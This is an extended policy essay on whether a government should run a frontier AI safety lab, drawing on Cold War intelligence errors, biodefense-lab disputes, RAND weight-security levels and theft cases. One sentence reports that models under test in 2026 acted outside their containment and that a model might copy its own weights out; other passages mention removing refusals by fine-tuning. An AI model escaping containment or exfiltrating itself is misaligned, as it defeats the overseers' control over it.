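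American intelligence repeatedly overestimated the Soviet Union in the 1950s. Between 1954 and 1957, officials credited it with hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built more than 2,500 of its own. The Soviet Union had about 30 of its main new bomber, the M-4, in 1956 and never produced more than 93. Soon afterward, American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had a lead in missiles. The CIA and the Air Force expected it to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960, but it had only a handful. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

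These cases are a warning to any government that wants a frontier lab because it believes a rival is ahead. Chinese planners could also overestimate the lab's capabilities, as American planners overestimated the Soviet missile force, and a program based on a mistake can still cause a real race, as the Manhattan Project did.

People remember these cases partly because the intelligence was wrong, so they do not show how often fears of a race are unfounded. Governments have also underestimated each other. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, and it took four. Better information about foreign programs would reduce both kinds of error, but it would have limited use in judging a lab whose activities look the same whether its purpose is safety or war.

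### How rivals have reacted so far

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, and several authors predicted that such a project would provoke China. Their evidence is indirect. Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists write about "asymmetric strategic stability", the idea that nuclear powers are safe as long as each remains vulnerable to the other. A superintelligent AI that could disarm China would remove American vulnerability, so Chinese strategists would probably object to it. But this writing shows what they value in nuclear strategy, not how they have reacted to an AI program.

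The AI Frontiers article and Chessen and Martell's article both appeared about five months after the Commission's recommendation, but neither cites a Chinese statement or budget that responded to it. The AI Frontiers article also appeared 11 weeks after Trump announced Stargate and cites no Chinese response to that either. DeepSeek released R1 the day before the announcement, so R1 could not have been a response to it. Chessen and Martell mention China's plan for 150 new nuclear reactors as evidence that it can build quickly, but the plan covers 2020 to 2035, so it began well before the Commission's report.

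The best available evidence suggests that China, overall, has not been drawn into a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in July 2025 that they did not think a race to AGI was under way, although political rhetoric had moved in that direction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. By then, nearly two years had passed since the Commission's report, which suggests that an advisory body's call for a race is not enough to start one. Katzke and Futerman judged, a month after the report, that the idea of a race to superintelligence had not yet had much influence on US military and industrial policy, so Chinese officials may have had nothing substantial to react to.

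The clearest Chinese reactions, such as the request for access to Mythos, have followed company launches, so they do not show what Beijing would do if a government owned the model.

The US Department of Energy trains AI models through its Genesis Mission. ExecutiveGov reports that Brookhaven National Laboratory will lead development of a model of the American electric grid under a three-year, $14.2 million award. More than 150 organizations contribute to the wider effort, and some of its software is open source. The award is about 2% of the estimated cost of a single training run for a lab three months behind the frontier, and a grid model cannot write malicious code or plan an attack. Even if rival states responded calmly to the grid model, that would be weak evidence of how they would view a general-purpose frontier model from the same department, which also maintains America's nuclear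 weapons.

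## What happened when biodefense laboratories were taken for weapons programs?

Biodefense laboratories study the germs and toxins that an enemy might use as weapons, so that governments can prepare vaccines, detectors and protective equipment. They are the closest precedent for a government lab that trains dangerous models to study them, because some of their work involves making dangerous agents before anyone can defend against them. For decades, governments have accused one another's laboratories of hiding weapons programs, and the most serious charge, against the Soviet Union, was true.

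A government may accuse a laboratory of developing weapons because it honestly misreads defensive work, because it already wants a weapons program of its own and needs a pretext, or because it is spreading propaganda it does not believe. A laboratory can correct some misreadings by being more open, but openness does little in the other two cases.

### A treaty that judges purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people, justifies the kind and the amount. *The vital importance of a web of prevention* calls this the general purpose criterion. Under it, the same experiment can be legal in a program that tests vaccines but illegal in one that prepares attacks.

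A list of banned germs would soon go out of date. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) defends the purpose test because it can adapt to new technology. But the test requires outsiders to judge a government's intentions. Britain's draft treaty of 1969 would have banned research aimed at making weapons and provided for verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The United States also allowed itself to study offensive uses of germs when it needed to know what defenses to build.

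In 1970 Milton Leitenberg, then at a peace research institute in Stockholm, looked for features of an experiment that would show whether it was meant for attack or defense. He recalls in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* that people's conclusions depended largely on what they already knew or suspected about the country's whole program, which he admitted was circular. A rival trying to interpret a secret training run has the same problem, because its conclusion depends mostly on how suspicious it already was.

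### The Soviet program and the belief in an American one

President Nixon ended the American offensive program in November 1969. The United States had destroyed its stocks by mid-1971 and later converted its main weapons sites, Fort Detrick in Maryland and Pine Bluff in Arkansas. It invited senior Soviet officials to visit, but they were dismissive.

The Soviet Union signed the Convention in 1972 and founded Biopreparat the next year. David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who later inspected its institutes, describes it in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) as a civilian cover for developing and producing biological weapons. In 1975 Moscow stated that it had no such weapons. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, admitted in September 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the Convention. The Los Angeles Times (1992) quotes him as saying that the offensive work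 had lasted from 1946 until March 1992.

The Soviets assumed that the United States had secretly kept its own biological weapons program, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). An American deception campaign may have strengthened this belief. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, says the belief "lent impetus, if not legitimacy" to the Soviet effort.

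The belief cannot explain why the Soviet program began. By Berdennikov's dates, the program was 26 years old when the Convention opened for signature, and the United States really did have biological weapons for most of that time. At most, the belief helps explain why the program continued and grew, and even that is uncertain because the documents are still secret and most of the information comes from people who worked in the civilian part. The leaders were not interested in seeing the closed American sites, which suggests that for them the American program was mainly a pretext, though their scientists may well have believed in it.

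### What each side saw on its visits

In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director at a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev with what Pasechnik had revealed, and in 1990 Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit Biopreparat sites. The two sides then negotiated over team size, vaccinations and access for so long that the institutes had time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

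The visitors went to four institutes in January 1991. Their hosts cited quarantine rules to keep them out of some laboratories. At one institute, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's former institute, officials said the milling machines were for grinding salt.

That December a Soviet team visited four American sites, three of which had contributed to the offensive program before 1969. The team saw crumbling storage bunkers and derelict equipment for filling weapons, and claimed that the United States had mothballed its program and could restart it. Kelly thought this was an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations.

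Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat and a member of the Soviet team, came to a different conclusion. He defected to the United States in 1992, and The Independent reports that he credits the visit with his change of heart. Alibek made a public career in America warning about biological weapons, so his account of his motives calls for some caution. But Kelly found his information valuable, and Alibek confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived its visitors.

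In September 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia issued a joint statement, known as the Trilateral Agreement, in which Russia promised to admit visitors to any non-military biological site at any time. American and British teams visited four sites in late 1993 and early 1994. At three of them the Russians defined the site's boundaries so narrowly that the visitors could not fully explore the buildings next door. The teams still found signs of suspicious activity since 1975, such as large-scale production in buildings hardened against attack, but they never got into the military laboratories.

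Russia had insisted on return visits, and the sites its experts saw included two in the United States owned by the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was worried about its trade secrets and let the Russians in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. The drug industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a verification protocol for the Convention. The visits had stopped long before then. The last exchange was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which Washington did not answer.

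Kelly concluded that the visits had confirmed what American and British intelligence already believed but had not produced a "smoking gun". Every Russian site could have served peaceful or military purposes, and the visitors relied on the defectors to judge whether they were being told the truth. In 1998 Alibek told RFE/RL that Russia was still developing biological weapons under the guise of defensive research. Russian officials replied that they were doing only defensive work, such as making better vaccines. A few years later the United States defended its own secret research in much the same way.

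### Three secret American projects

On September 4, 2001, the New York Times revealed three secret projects that the US government had justified as defensive. *Biological Threat Assessment* (Tucker, 2004) describes them.

| Project | Agency in charge | What it involved | What the agency wanted to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Rebuilding and testing a small Soviet-designed germ bomb | How well the weapon would spread germs |
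| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Building a mock weapons plant from ordinary commercial equipment | Whether somebody else could do it, and do it unnoticed |
| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | Planning to reproduce an altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had made | Whether the American vaccine worked against it |

The George W. Bush administration said that all three were legal because their intent was defensive. Several international lawyers disagreed about Clear Vision. They argued that the purpose test covers only germs and toxins, and that the Convention bans the weapons that deliver them whatever their purpose. Otherwise, they argued, a state could collect all the parts of a biological weapon and call it research. Leitenberg reports that a State Department legal adviser also objected to Clear Vision, and that the National Security Council official responsible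 for biological weapons issues had not known about the other two projects.

Members of the Convention exchange annual declarations about their biodefense work. Diplomats told Rissanen (2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*) that the United States had presented its own declarations as an example to others but had left these projects out. Tucker thought that if Iran had done the same work in secret, Washington would almost certainly have accused it of violating the Convention.

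The exposure of the American projects embarrassed the United States, but evidence of damage is harder to find. European governments, which had supported the verification protocol, said little in public, and the attacks of September 11 came a week later. One European official worried that other countries could now more easily pass off their own weapons work as biodefense, using the American projects as a pretext. No state is known to have started a weapons program in response, although such a program would be secret.

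### The dispute over threat characterization

After the 2001 attacks, the new Department of Homeland Security made this kind of work permanent. Its National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) at Fort Detrick does threat characterization, laboratory research into what an attacker could do with a germ and how well existing defenses would work against it. On February 9, 2004, NBACC's deputy director, Lieutenant Colonel George Korch, presented its plans at a Defense Department pest management workshop in Florida. Anyone could download his slides until about April.

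Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel objected in *Biodefense crossing the line* (2004) that some of the planned work might go beyond defense and break the Convention. They were hard to dismiss as hostile outsiders, because James Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, and Richard Spertzel had worked at the Army's main biodefense laboratory and with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

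Tucker made a broader argument that the research prepared for attackers who did not yet exist, since terrorists were then using crude methods and standard agents. Scientists also guess badly at what an enemy will invent because they tend to assume the enemy thinks as they do. Because other states cannot check American intentions, they would respond to American capabilities, and Tucker feared this "biological security dilemma" would start a new arms race. He considered theft by trusted insiders a greater risk than a break-in, and noted that the anthrax letters of 2001 appeared to come from someone with biodefense experience. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006) similarly warned that threat assessment could encourage other countries to start "defensive" programs of their own.

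In its defense, the Bush administration argued that a new vaccine or drug takes time to develop, so a country that waits until a new threat appears may have nothing ready. Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, called threat characterization a critical part of national biodefense because threat assessments help policymakers decide which countermeasures to fund first. They also accepted that it needs strict rules to keep it legal.

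Colonel Gerald Parker, who ran the department's threat analysis program, offered one such rule. He said NBACC would make germs more dangerous only if it had confirmed information that somebody else had already done so and that American defenses might not work as a result. It would not do so to explore "what-if" questions. Tucker replied that other countries could still suspect a cover for weapons work. Project Jefferson supports his point, because it was meant to copy something Russian scientists had already made and it still drew criticism.

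Parker's rule would also allow one of the two main designs for a government AI lab and forbid the other. A lab that trails the companies would satisfy the rule, because it studies abilities that somebody else's models already have. Hammond's lab would break it by looking for new abilities years before companies found them. The rule is easier to apply to AI because anyone can see what the companies' released models do, whereas a foreign government could not check the secret intelligence Parker relied on.

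NBACC also had an internal group of senior officials who judged whether each project complied with the Convention before it began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007). If the group could not agree, the Secretary of Homeland Security reportedly decided. Critics wanted other agencies or the White House to take part. A broader review might have caught a legal mistake, but it would not have reassured a foreign government, which could see neither the reviews nor much of the research. The center's designers made the whole building suitable for classified work and expected more than 95% of its roughly 120 staff to need top-secret clearance.

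### Mistakes about other countries' laboratories

In June 2001 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group working in Germany and the United States, accused the German armed forces of crossing into offensive research. Part of its evidence was that a military laboratory had a bacterium that resisted some antibiotics. Leitenberg found that the strain was already resistant when it came from a Swedish defense laboratory, and that the resistance was a routine research tool. The group later accepted that the German military had no aggressive intentions, but it still wanted the bacteria destroyed. It had made an honest mistake, and a few facts about the strain's origin were enough to correct its central charge.

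Governments have found it harder to back down from such accusations. In May 2002 the American official John Bolton accused Cuba, without giving evidence, of having "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort". Secretary of State Colin Powell soon explained that Cuba had the capacity for such research, which is also true of most countries in Europe. Fidel Castro replied that Cuba's institutes were open to visitors. That October an American research group visited nine sites, but only five were among the 11 relevant institutes that Cuba had listed in its declarations and papers. In 2004 Bolton conceded that the intelligence on Cuba was "problematic" but still called the country a threat. It is unclear whether he had misread Cuba's laboratories or exaggerated what he knew.

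Chinese suspicions of the United States look more sincere, though some rest on bad information. Leitenberg thought Chinese officials really believed the United States had an offensive program. At a meeting in Beijing in April 2001, a senior arms control official said that defensive research "can easily be offensive". A Chinese military scientist supported the suspicion by citing an interview in which a Pentagon official had supposedly called for research on offensive biological weapons, but the official had not called for this in the interview. During the negotiations on a verification protocol, China pressed for the United States to declare all its biodefense work, which the Americans had not done.

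### Russia's claims about Ukraine

Russia had complained for years about American-funded biological research in former Soviet states. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) reports that its accusations became more forceful in the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia then said that Ukraine and the United States were running a biological weapons program in Ukrainian laboratories, which both governments denied.

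Russia raised the claims repeatedly at the UN Security Council, sent the United States a diplomatic note in June and called a formal meeting of the Convention's members in September. The members did not agree on whether the claims had merit. In October Russia took its case to the Council under Article VI of the Convention, which lets members file complaints about violations. It attached a 310-page document and a draft resolution to set up an investigation. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) noted that this would have been the first investigation the Council had ordered under the Convention.

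In the Council's November 2 vote, Russia and China voted in favor, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The resolution needed nine votes in favor, so it would have failed even without a veto. The New Arab's *Russia fails in UN Security Council bid for Ukraine, US bioweapons inquiry* reported that UN disarmament officials had long said they knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine.

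The timing of the campaign and the lack of outside support suggest propaganda, although nobody can show what Russian leaders privately believed. The abstentions are difficult to interpret. India, which abstained, said that members should deal with such matters under the Convention's own provisions and through consultation, which neither endorses nor rejects the charge. The laboratories were never secret in the way the 2001 projects were. That openness did not prevent the campaign, but it may have helped limit its support to two votes.

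### How far the comparison applies to AI

In 1993 the US Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center drew up a list of signs that might distinguish a biological weapons facility from an ordinary commercial one. Leitenberg reproduces the list and cautions that a single sign may prove nothing. A government AI safety lab would show several of the signs that concern money, staff and security.

| What the 1993 list expected of a weapons facility | What it expected of an ordinary facility | What a government AI safety lab would probably have |
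|---|---|---|
| Military funding | Private or non-military funding | State funding, possibly through a department with defense duties |
| High salaries | Normal salaries | High salaries, to compete with AI companies |
| An elite staff, trained abroad | A locally trained staff | Engineers from the leading companies, many of them foreign |
| Guards and security clearances | Badges at most | Strict access controls to protect the weights |
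| No commercial products | Commercial products | No commercial products |

Biodefense labs and a government AI lab both have good reasons for secrecy, but secrecy makes their work look more suspicious. After 2001 the United States tightened controls on dangerous germs to prevent theft, and Tucker observed that this also made biodefense harder for outsiders to see. An AI lab that guards its weights would have the same problem. If it trained a model to deceive people or break into networks, it would also face the question Clear Vision raised about how closely a defender may copy the weapon it wants to stop.

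Leitenberg thought intelligence agencies should stay out of biodefense, because their involvement makes outsiders suspicious and their work is inevitably secret. Soviet, Iraqi and American intelligence agencies had all taken part in offensive biological programs or broken the rules. In 1975 investigators found that the CIA had kept germs and toxins that Nixon had ordered the government to destroy. A safety lab that depended on the National Security Agency to test its models' hacking skills would invite the same suspicion, even if the tests were purely defensive.

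However, companies already sell frontier models to the public, and no company sells weapons-grade anthrax. A state that makes anthrax powder has to explain why, whereas a state that trains a chatbot equal to last year's commercial ones is doing what several companies have done. Medical researchers share many methods with weapons programs, but the overlap with civilian work is much larger in AI, at least until the government's model can do things that commercial models cannot.

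AI also has no equivalent of the Convention. Nobody can accuse the lab of breaking a ban on frontier models, and a state that wants its own model can build one openly, so it needs a pretext less than the Soviet Union did. But governments have no agreed definition of a legitimate purpose, and no treaty procedure for requesting an explanation when they are worried. The Convention's procedures did not settle the dispute over Ukraine, but they required Russia to present its evidence and gave other governments a chance to respond.

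A frontier training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so it is much harder to hide than a germ laboratory. Project Bacchus partly tested whether anyone would notice a small weapons plant under construction. Foreign intelligence agencies could probably find the AI lab's data center and estimate its computing power, which would make it harder to overestimate the program as badly as Americans once overestimated the Soviet missile force. Once training ended, however, the government could copy the weights to an ordinary military data center, which would be as closed to foreign visitors as Russia's military laboratories were.

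## Could the lab keep its model weights from foreign spies?

A foreign spy could copy the weights as easily as the government could, and the spy's government would then have the model without any of the lab's controls.

### What a thief would get

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while producing about 750 words of text with a trained model costs less than half a cent. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only enough chips to run the model and a description of its architecture, meaning how its calculations fit together, which an engineer may be able to work out from the weights. The thief can also train the model a little further so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

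RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking, about what the final training run might cost a lab three months behind the frontier. North Korea could not train such a model itself, and states like it would gain the most from stealing one. China would gain less because its own companies are not far behind.

Stealing the weights would not give a foreign government the chips needed to serve millions of users, the staff who trained the model, the versions they build next or most of the know-how. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a developer's best techniques are scattered across source code, documents, messages and people's memories. That makes the techniques harder to steal all at once but also harder to guard, since someone can give one away in a brief conversation. Their main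 recommendation is to compartmentalize, so that few people know the whole of anything important. In a research lab, this would also stop scientists from learning from one another.

### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of security

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. These include guessing passwords, bribing employees, sending a spy to apply for a job and breaking in with weapons. The experts estimated how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each method. RAND then described five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each class of attacker, with each level including the measures of those below it.

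| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard, two independent layers of defense |
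| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by the leading intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, integrity tests of employees, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the strongest states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who goes near them, eight independent layers |

Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably feasible for states but not for the first three classes of attacker, so a company that has faced only criminals may not have prepared for them. RAND concluded that nobody could reach Security Level 5 (SL5) in 2024, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. It also thought that ordinary commercial products could not protect any internet-connected system from a capable and determined state.

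The experts agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

RAND's conclusion is a good argument for government help with security but a weaker one for a government model, because intelligence agencies could help companies protect the models they already have.

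### Where companies stood in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at about SL3, meaning they could probably stop criminals and dishonest employees but not a well-resourced state. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk, puts most of them at SL2 or SL3 and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic describes its weights as highly protected against most attackers, including organized criminals and corporate spies, which is roughly SL3. None of these judgments comes from an independent audit.

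*Closing the AI Security Gap* also lists recent lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026 a configuration mistake revealed information about Mythos Preview before its planned announcement, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. The commentary does not report that anyone took weights in these incidents, but the April breach shows how an outside supplier can undo a company's own precautions.

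Anthropic has adopted some stronger measures. Its February 2026 risk report describes machines that run only approved programs, and limits on how much data can leave its network. Anthropic enforces those limits through the network, whereas SL4 calls for hardware that software cannot override.

Some of the engineering for SL5 is also under way. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility for running finished models, with separate compartments, one-way data links, and software that does not change. The design suits a model that only needs to answer questions, but would suit a safety lab less well because the lab's researchers would constantly change the model and the software they use to study it.

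### How a government lab would compare

A government can require security clearances, prosecute people who leak classified information and order its intelligence agencies to help. SL5 calls for the level of protection given to the most sensitive American secrets, which some government buildings already provide. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends data centers with no outside connection. Even the president could not stop a training run remotely and would have to send the order through a designated member of the project.

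The lab's largest advantage might be having no customers. Suppose the lab and a company each have a model whose weights take up 2 terabytes. If the company sends its customers a trillion tokens of text a day, that is roughly 4 terabytes, so any limit on its outgoing data has to allow through twice the size of the weights every day. If the lab's scientists need to take out only 2 gigabytes of results a day, the lab can build that limit into its hardware, and stealing the weights over the network would take at least 1,000 days.

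RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. A lab without customers would face less of that harm, but the limits would still hinder scientists studying the model's internal workings. In a model with 100 layers that each pass on 10,000 two-byte numbers, recording those numbers for a single token takes about 2 megabytes. The scientists would quickly exceed the daily limit, so they would have to do their analysis inside the secure site.

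The lab would have a harder time protecting its weights than a company does, because a company can keep nearly everyone away from them, while the lab would train its model so that scientists could examine and change it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defense institute RUSI, rates the dangers of giving outside evaluators different kinds of access. It rates the risk of theft as medium for evaluators who can only question a model, since they could train an imitation on its answers, and high for those who can read the weights. It rates permission to change the weights as the most dangerous kind of access overall, because an intruder could use it to remove safeguards or plant hidden behavior.

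Hurel and colleagues had Google's support and did not cover government regulators, so their ratings should not be read as a judgment of a public lab. But the lab's own scientists would need daily access of the kind they rate as most dangerous. Their remedies include screening staff, logging every session, making passwords expire automatically and keeping the weights in protected hardware from which users cannot export files. These measures would let more scientists work on the model safely, though the work would be slower and less convenient.

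Good oversight would widen access further. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board with the same access to buildings, information and staff as contractors on site, along with separate teams for auditing and for monitoring risk. A foreign agency could try to recruit any of these people. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants any member of the technical staff to be able to halt a training run. She concedes that a saboteur could abuse this power, so she would require a senior official's approval for any pause of more than an hour.

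A government lab would also need commercial chips, and its builders and software suppliers would know something about its systems. SL5 calls for equipment and software made by the organization itself or by an extremely reliable source, which is difficult for anyone who needs thousands of the newest chips. Public purchasing rules can slow the replacement of a vulnerable product. A company can usually change suppliers faster, but it has a stronger incentive to skip security work that delays its next release.

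The state's involvement could also make the lab a more attractive target. RAND distinguishes the ordinary operations that leading states can carry out more than a hundred times a year from the handful they treat as top priority. A foreign agency that would make only an ordinary attempt on a company's model might give a secret government model top priority, especially if it suspected a weapons program. The lab would then need SL5 to be as safe as a company that faced only ordinary attempts would be with SL4.

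The lab would hold other secrets, including notes on how to defeat the safeguards of models that companies had lent it. Hurel and colleagues warn that test results can show attackers a model's known weaknesses. A spy might value these notes more than the lab's weights, because they would apply to products that millions of people use. Institutes that only test models already hold such information, so a lab that stopped training would still have to protect it.

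The model itself might even copy its weights out of the lab, because in 2026 several models under test acted outside the environments their developers had meant to contain them in.

### What governments have lost

The Manhattan Project put its bomb laboratory on a remote mesa at Los Alamos, New Mexico, with guards, fences, and censors who read the mail. These measures did little to stop people who were allowed inside, and at least three people who worked there passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, described the plutonium bomb in detail. British officials had let him do secret work even though a German consul had reported him as a communist in 1934. The spies also included Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was 18 when he arrived, and David Greenglass, an American machinist in the Army.

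After stealing the bomb design, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. A state that stole the lab's weights could be using the model within days if it had suitable chips.

The files used to grant security clearances are themselves worth stealing. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management announced that hackers had taken records from background checks on 21.5 million people. Applicants had described their debts, drug use and foreign contacts, which would help a foreign agency bribe or blackmail them. The hackers, whom American officials linked to China, got in with a contractor's login. The agency's inspector general had warned for years about its poor security.

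The loss of the National Security Agency's hacking tools shows how much damage can follow a theft. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the tools, and in April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. Attackers used EternalBlue the next month to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, and in June to spread NotPetya, which destroyed data. According to RAND, WannaCry affected 200,000 computers in 150 countries and NotPetya cost more than $10 billion. American and British officials blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

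Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, so many of the victims could have protected themselves. A stolen model that was good at hacking would be harder to defend against. Defenders could fix each flaw it found, but the thieves could keep using it to look for more.

The Central Intelligence Agency also lost hacking tools, and did not notice until WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017. A jury later convicted a former CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, of the theft. An internal review concluded that the agency might still not have known if a foreign state had taken the tools and kept the theft secret. A state that stole the lab's weights would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

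The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, has a better record on its most important secrets. In 2020 Russian hackers entered its systems through a software update from SolarWinds, a supplier, but the Department of Energy said they had reached only business networks. In July 2025 hackers got in through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program, and officials reported no known loss of classified information. Hackers can evidently break into an agency's office computers without getting what it keeps on separate networks.

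Attackers can still get into a separate network. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had no internet connection, but a computer worm called Stuxnet got in, probably on a USB drive, and damaged the centrifuges. Stealing weights is harder in one respect, because the attacker also has to get terabytes of data out. An insider could carry them out on a drive smaller than a phone, which is why SL5 requires supervision for everyone who has access.

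These cases do not show how often governments fail, because unsuccessful thefts are rarely announced. They may also understate the problem, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Companies have also lost sensitive material through people with legitimate access, as Los Alamos did. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody soon posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing details of the computer systems on which Google trains its models.

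### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can sometimes imitate a company's model without breaking in, by training its own model on the company's model's answers, a technique called distillation. RAND lists this among its 38 attack methods, and Hurel and colleagues count it as theft because it can produce a working imitation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

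A lab that gave the public no access to its model would be nearly immune to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs. This would protect the lab's investment but do little to hold rivals back, because they could distill private companies' models instead. If those models were as strong as the lab's, distilling them would be cheaper and less risky than stealing the lab's weights.

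Distillation is more limited than theft. The imitator needs a capable model of its own to start from, and it learns only from the answers it can obtain. If a company blocks answers about how to attack a power grid or alter a virus, an imitator gets few examples of those skills, although the weights may still contain them. The company can also detect suspicious accounts and close them. Spies would therefore still have good reason to steal a model whose owner had withheld its dangerous abilities from the public.

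### Does one more model add to the danger?

Suppose four companies have models as strong as the lab's, and a rival has a 10% chance each year of stealing each one. If the thefts are independent, the rival's chance of getting at least one model is 34% a year. Adding a government lab with a 5% annual chance of theft raises this to 38%. If the lab were the only organization with such a model, building the model would raise the chance from zero to 5%. If the lab replaced the companies, as the proposed MAGIC consortium would, the chance would fall from 34% to 5%.

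The percentages are invented, and real thefts would not be independent. A state that can rob one company can probably rob another, so an extra target adds less risk than the calculation implies. Still, however secure the lab is, it can reduce the risk of theft only by replacing less secure holders. If it trains a model in addition to the companies, it can only add to the risk, though the increase is small if its model resembles theirs, and close to zero if the lab stays so far behind that anyone can download a better model.

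*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that developers should guard some internal models more heavily than their public products, including models with their safeguards removed, models deliberately trained to misbehave and models with extra training in dangerous skills. It recommends security that could withstand leading state hackers, roughly Security Level 4 (SL4). Safety researchers most need these kinds of model, and a government lab would probably have many of them.

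Some of the lab's models would be more useful to a spy than others. The theft of a version without safeguards would add little danger, since a thief can remove the safeguards from an ordinary copy. A model trained to deceive its users would be a poor tool for a foreign government. The serious loss would be a model with extra training in biology or hacking, which the lab might create to find out how dangerous a future system could become. That model could have abilities that no public model had, even if the lab was months behind the frontier in general capability.

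Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a detailed plan for responding to the theft of weights, including diplomacy with the state that took them, because nobody can recall a copied model. Even a company with strong security would need such a plan, so a government lab may benefit more from keeping fewer dangerous models. It could delete a model after an experiment and keep the data and instructions for making it again, which a company cannot do with a model it is selling. However, other scientists could then check the result only by repeating the training. The lab would also need to protect the instructions, although a thief would still have to train the model.

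## Should the lab publish its model weights?

If the lab published its weights, anyone could download, run and change the model, so the lab would no longer have to guard the weights against theft. Switzerland has already published a publicly funded model, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has proposed a British one. The lab could also publish only some of its work, share the weights with a few people, or delay publication.

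### What the public would gain

Taxpayers would have paid for the model, which is a reason to let them use it, but the lab could do that without publishing the weights. Swiss academics can use their country's public model through a service that the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre runs (CSCS, 2026). Governments also pay for many things they do not hand out. Publishing the weights would give the model to foreign companies too, whose governments would have paid nothing for it.

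The scientific argument is stronger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders with the weights can check a developer's claims, study the model's internal workings and attack it with the same tools a criminal would use. Concordia AI, a safety organization, wrote it with Z.ai, which publishes its own models' weights and so has an interest in the conclusion. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, a startup that released two open-weight models in July 2026, similarly argues that researchers learned how easily people can defeat a model's refusals only because they could study open weights. A government lab founded to do safety research would find this argument hard to reject.

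To repeat the lab's experiments, outsiders would need the training data, the code and the copies of the model that the lab saved during training, as well as the weights.

Publication might also reassure rival states, which could test the model themselves. They still could not tell whether the lab had a stronger unpublished model, just as the American biodefense declarations left out three secret projects. The security benefit is also limited, because the lab would still have to protect its newest model and any model with extra training in biology or hacking. If the lab promised to publish within six months, a thief would at least gain no more than a six-month head start.

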